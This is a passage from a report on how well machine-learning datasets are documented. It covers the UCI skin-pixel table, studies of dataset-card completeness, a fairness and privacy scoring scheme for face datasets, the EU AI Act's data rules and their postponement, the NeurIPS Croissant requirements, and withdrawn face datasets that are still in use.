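| Why did the makers create it? | Probably for their 2009 papers on finding skin and on digital make-up | Inferred |
| When did they create it? | Perhaps in 2009, the year in the suggested citation, and no later than 2012 | Inferred |
| Who paid for it? | No record | Unrecoverable |
| What does it contain? | 50,859 skin pixels and 194,198 others | Known |
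| How many people supplied the skin pixels? | At most 1,570 (994 in colour FERET and 576 in PAL) | Inferred |
| What share came from each race, sex and age group? | No record | Unrecoverable |
| Which pixels came from the same person? | No record | Unrecoverable |
| Who or what decided that a pixel was skin? | No record | Unrecoverable |
| Did the people consent? | They signed releases for the photographs, but probably knew nothing of this table | Inferred |
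| What is it good for? | Teaching, and comparing simple colour classifiers | Inferred |
| What should nobody use it for? | Showing that software works equally well on all skin tones | Inferred |
| Who may use it? | Anyone who gives credit, under a Creative Commons licence | Known |
| Has anyone corrected it? | Apparently not | Inferred |

The known answers describe the file, and most of those that can't be recovered are about the people in it. The repository page lists the dataset as having no missing values, which is true because every row has three colour values and a label. Gebru and colleagues ask a more useful question, which is what information is missing from the entries and why. To answer it, Bhatt and Dhall would have had to mention that they had not kept the link between each pixel and its photograph. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the dataset makes relationships between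 entries explicit. The correct answer, "no", would have warned users against splitting the rows at random.

### How completely people fill in the documents

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin looked for this kind of information on the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. UCI's pages were the least complete on average. The table shows the share of pages with each piece of information.

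| Information | All 100 datasets | UCI's 25 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 90% | 96% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% | 100% |
| How the makers acquired the data | 53% | 36% |
| When they collected it | 19% | 12% |
| Whether people consented (datasets about people only) | 5% | 0% |
| Uses the makers advise against | 2% | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues checked only the download pages, so some of the missing information may have been in linked papers. They also recorded whether information was present without checking that it was correct.

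The design of the repository strongly affected what was documented. Every UCI page linked to papers that used the dataset, but no Kaggle or OpenML page did. Every OpenML page gave a licence, but only 48% of Hugging Face pages did. Rondina and colleagues attribute these differences to the fields built into each website's pages, which suggests that a repository could get many more dataset makers to report composition by adding a field for it.

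Popular datasets have better documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, the description pages on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may document a dataset more carefully when many people use it.

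A card can have all the standard headings and still contain little information. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that Hugging Face enforced the use of its standard headings, so none of the 321 cards studied lacked a main section. Yet the cards included, in full or in part, only 17% of the expected content on how the dataset was created and 9% of that on considerations for users, such as biases. They included 68% of the expected content for the basic description.

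Research papers are more informative. Arda and colleagues looked for Croissant's 30 fields in 602 papers about datasets and found that each paper contained 64% of the fields on average. More than 90% of the papers included a discussion of limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the dates of data collection. A language model extracted the information, and people checked the results for only 102 of the papers.

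Arda and colleagues want software to draft these records from papers and authors to correct the drafts. This would save time, but Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset makers to think about their choices. Software also cannot extract a fact that nobody wrote down, such as the number of people whose images supplied UCI's pixels.

### Scoring a dataset

Some researchers have tried to reduce a dataset's documentation and composition to a score. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, scored 52 face datasets and eight collections of chest X-rays. For face datasets, the fairness score has a maximum of 5:

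Fairness = sum over four attributes of (inclusivity × diversity) + label score

The attributes are sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. Inclusivity is the number of groups present divided by the number on the researchers' list, which has three sexes, six skin types, nine ethnic groups and ten age bands. Diversity measures how evenly the entries are spread over the k groups that are present, where p is each group's share:

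Diversity = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln k

It equals 1 when all the groups are the same size and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the entries. The label score is 1 if people labelled themselves, 0.67 if software labelled them and 0.33 if annotators did.

For example, the formula reproduces, to within rounding, the published score of 1.33 for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the set of official portraits used in *Gender Shades*.

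| Part of the score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 of 3 groups × 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Skin tone | 2 of 6 groups × 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Ethnicity and age | No labels | 0 |
| Label score | Annotators judged the photographs | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.33 |

Mittal and colleagues therefore seem to have counted only "lighter" and "darker" skin, although the benchmark has six skin types. Counting all six could have raised the total to as much as 1.99 for the same photographs.

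The other two scores are counts. Privacy starts at 6 and loses a point for each kind of revealing label, such as names, locations, medical conditions or sensitive attributes like race. Compliance is scored out of 3, with one point each for approval by an ethics board or similar body, consent, and a way for people to have their data removed or corrected. The combined score divides each of the three by its maximum and averages the results.

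| Dataset | Fairness (of 5) | Privacy (of 6) | Compliance (of 3) | Combined (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | 1.56 | 5 | 3 | 0.71 |
| UTKFace | 2.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 10k US Adult Faces | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| FairFace | 2.54 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | 1.50 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Caltech 10K Web Faces | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1.33 | 4 | 0 | 0.31 |

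Only four of the 52 face datasets scored above 2 for fairness, and only five scored above 1 for compliance. The compliance result is more useful because it rests on simple questions that anyone can check. However, a missing answer counts as a "no", so some dataset makers may have obtained consent without saying so.

The combined score is a poor guide to which dataset to choose. Caltech 10K Web Faces has no demographic labels and no recorded consent, but it scores higher than the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark because a dataset without labels gets the full privacy score. Labels make it possible to check fairness but also reveal sensitive facts, a conflict Mittal and colleagues call the "fairness-privacy paradox". Publishing totals instead of a label for each person would protect privacy, but it would prevent outsiders from measuring accuracy by group.

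The label score is also questionable. Mittal and colleagues rate software above human annotators because it is more consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong, as Dong and colleagues found when they tested a gender classifier.

A dataset could also score well on each attribute separately while having no older Asian women. Bahiru and colleagues address this by dividing the share of the smallest combination of age, race and gender by the share of the largest. PAL scores zero on this measure, even with only four age bands and three racial categories, because several of its combinations are empty. However, the measure does not distinguish a dataset with one empty combination from a dataset with twenty, since both score zero.

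### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to know much of what a datasheet contains, though it doesn't require anyone to publish one. Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses, which include law enforcement and, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, biometrics. The biometrics entry exempts software that only checks whether people are who they claim to be, as a passport gate does.

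The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers training, validation and test data. Among other things, developers must:

- establish where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it
- state what they assume the data measures
- look for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them
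- identify gaps in the data and how to fill them

The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also suit the groups of people the system will be used on and the places where it will operate. Developers may combine several datasets to meet these standards.

Article 10 sets no minimum number of people per group and does not say whether a dataset should match the population or cover every group well. A developer whose sample matched the population but had only a handful of people from a small group would have trouble arguing that it was sufficient for finding bias, though the article doesn't settle the point. A developer who relied only on the UCI skin table would be in a worse position because they couldn't show whose skin it represents.

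These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers police uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities being slow to set up systems for checking compliance.

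The amending law also changed the rules on using sensitive data, such as race, to look for bias. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 4a, which extends an existing exception from the developers of high-risk systems to their users and to other AI systems. Those covered may process such data only if no alternative, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

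These safeguards protect the people in the data, but they also prevent a developer who relies on the exception from giving its labelled test set to outside researchers. The public may not see the developer's own findings either, because the act's technical documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products. Smaller companies can submit it on a simplified form.

### Whether documentation improves anything

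Critics object that documentation changes little unless somebody enforces it, and that it can make poor data look respectable. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that researchers have cited the papers on datasheets and model cards more than 2,000 times each, but studies still find such documents inconsistent, incomplete and unsupported by organisational incentives. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that an honest datasheet can expose its makers to legal risk, which gives companies a reason to leave things out.

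The OpenML copy of the UCI dataset repeats Bhatt and Dhall's unsupported claim about the diversity of the faces almost word for word. A reader who finds the claim in both places may think it has more support than it does.

A well-documented dataset can also be badly skewed. Gebru and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild for one of their sample datasheets, largely because its makers provided "exemplary documentation". But the estimate that it was mostly male and white came from outside researchers, seven years after its release. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove a dataset's composition.

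An accurate document may still hide a problem in one part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a collection covering four countries and four languages, and considers its data statement a model of good practice. For the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The data statement did not show this because it described the collection as a whole. A face dataset could have the same weakness if annotators agreed about white faces but not about Latino or Middle Eastern ones, and its makers reported only the overall agreement.

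The objection is weaker against documents that somebody checks. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now requires Croissant files with responsible-AI fields for new datasets. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, told authors that the conference would flag submissions without them during review. In its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, NeurIPS asks authors to name the tasks their dataset was not designed for and the conditions in which they expect it to fail. Only two of the 100 popular datasets in Rondina's study included such advice.

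The requirement will probably get authors to fill in many empty fields, but judging by Hugging Face's headings, their answers may not be useful. Reviewers would have to read the text and ask for counts where an author has written only "diverse". Enforcement also makes submission harder for some authors. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors reported difficulties, mainly with hosting their datasets and producing Croissant files.

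These studies all measure whether people write the documents, not whether software becomes fairer. The best evidence of an effect on software comes from the two audits of gender classifiers, since all three companies in the first audit had improved by the second. But outsiders did the testing and named the companies, so a developer's own model card might not have had the same effect. According to *MetaGAI*, many model cards also lack complete sections on testing and limitations.

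### Withdrawn datasets still in use

Documentation is also supposed to tell users when a dataset is no longer fit for use. Mittal and colleagues describe a study by Peng and colleagues of nearly 1,000 papers that cite three problematic datasets: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which came from cameras on a university campus. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC have withdrawn them.

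Withdrawing a dataset removes the official download, but not existing copies or the datasets derived from them. Three years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, Kolla and Savadamuthu published results for a network trained on MS1MV3, which is derived from it. In 2026, Öztürk and colleagues and Linghu and colleagues each tested software on Racial Faces in the Wild, whose pictures also come from MS-Celeb-1M.

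Even an audit can miss that a dataset came from a withdrawn collection. Mittal and colleagues excluded withdrawn datasets from their scoring but included Racial Faces in the Wild, because their rule considered only the status of each dataset and not that of its source.

A datasheet could prevent this oversight by naming every source collection and the version its makers used. If Croissant files carried the same information, a repository could automatically find and flag every dataset derived from a withdrawn one. In Rondina's sample, however, only 9% of the datasets had a DOI, an identifier that stays the same when a dataset's web address changes. None listed corrections or explained what would happen to older versions.

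Deleting every descendant would also remove Racial Faces in the Wild, which researchers use to look for racial bias. Without it, they could not compare new programs with old ones on the same faces. That is a reason to build a replacement from pictures of volunteers, as Sony has done with FHIBE, but a replacement does not give the people in the old pictures any say over those pictures.

Software trained on a withdrawn dataset is even harder to deal with. Mittal and colleagues propose adding datasheet questions about what happens to a trained model when someone asks for their data to be removed. Most dataset creators could not give a reassuring answer, because methods for removing the influence of particular examples from a model are still far from perfect. The UCI table has a milder version of the problem. If a PAL volunteer asked for her pixels to be removed, nobody could tell which rows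 to delete, although the colours alone would not identify her.
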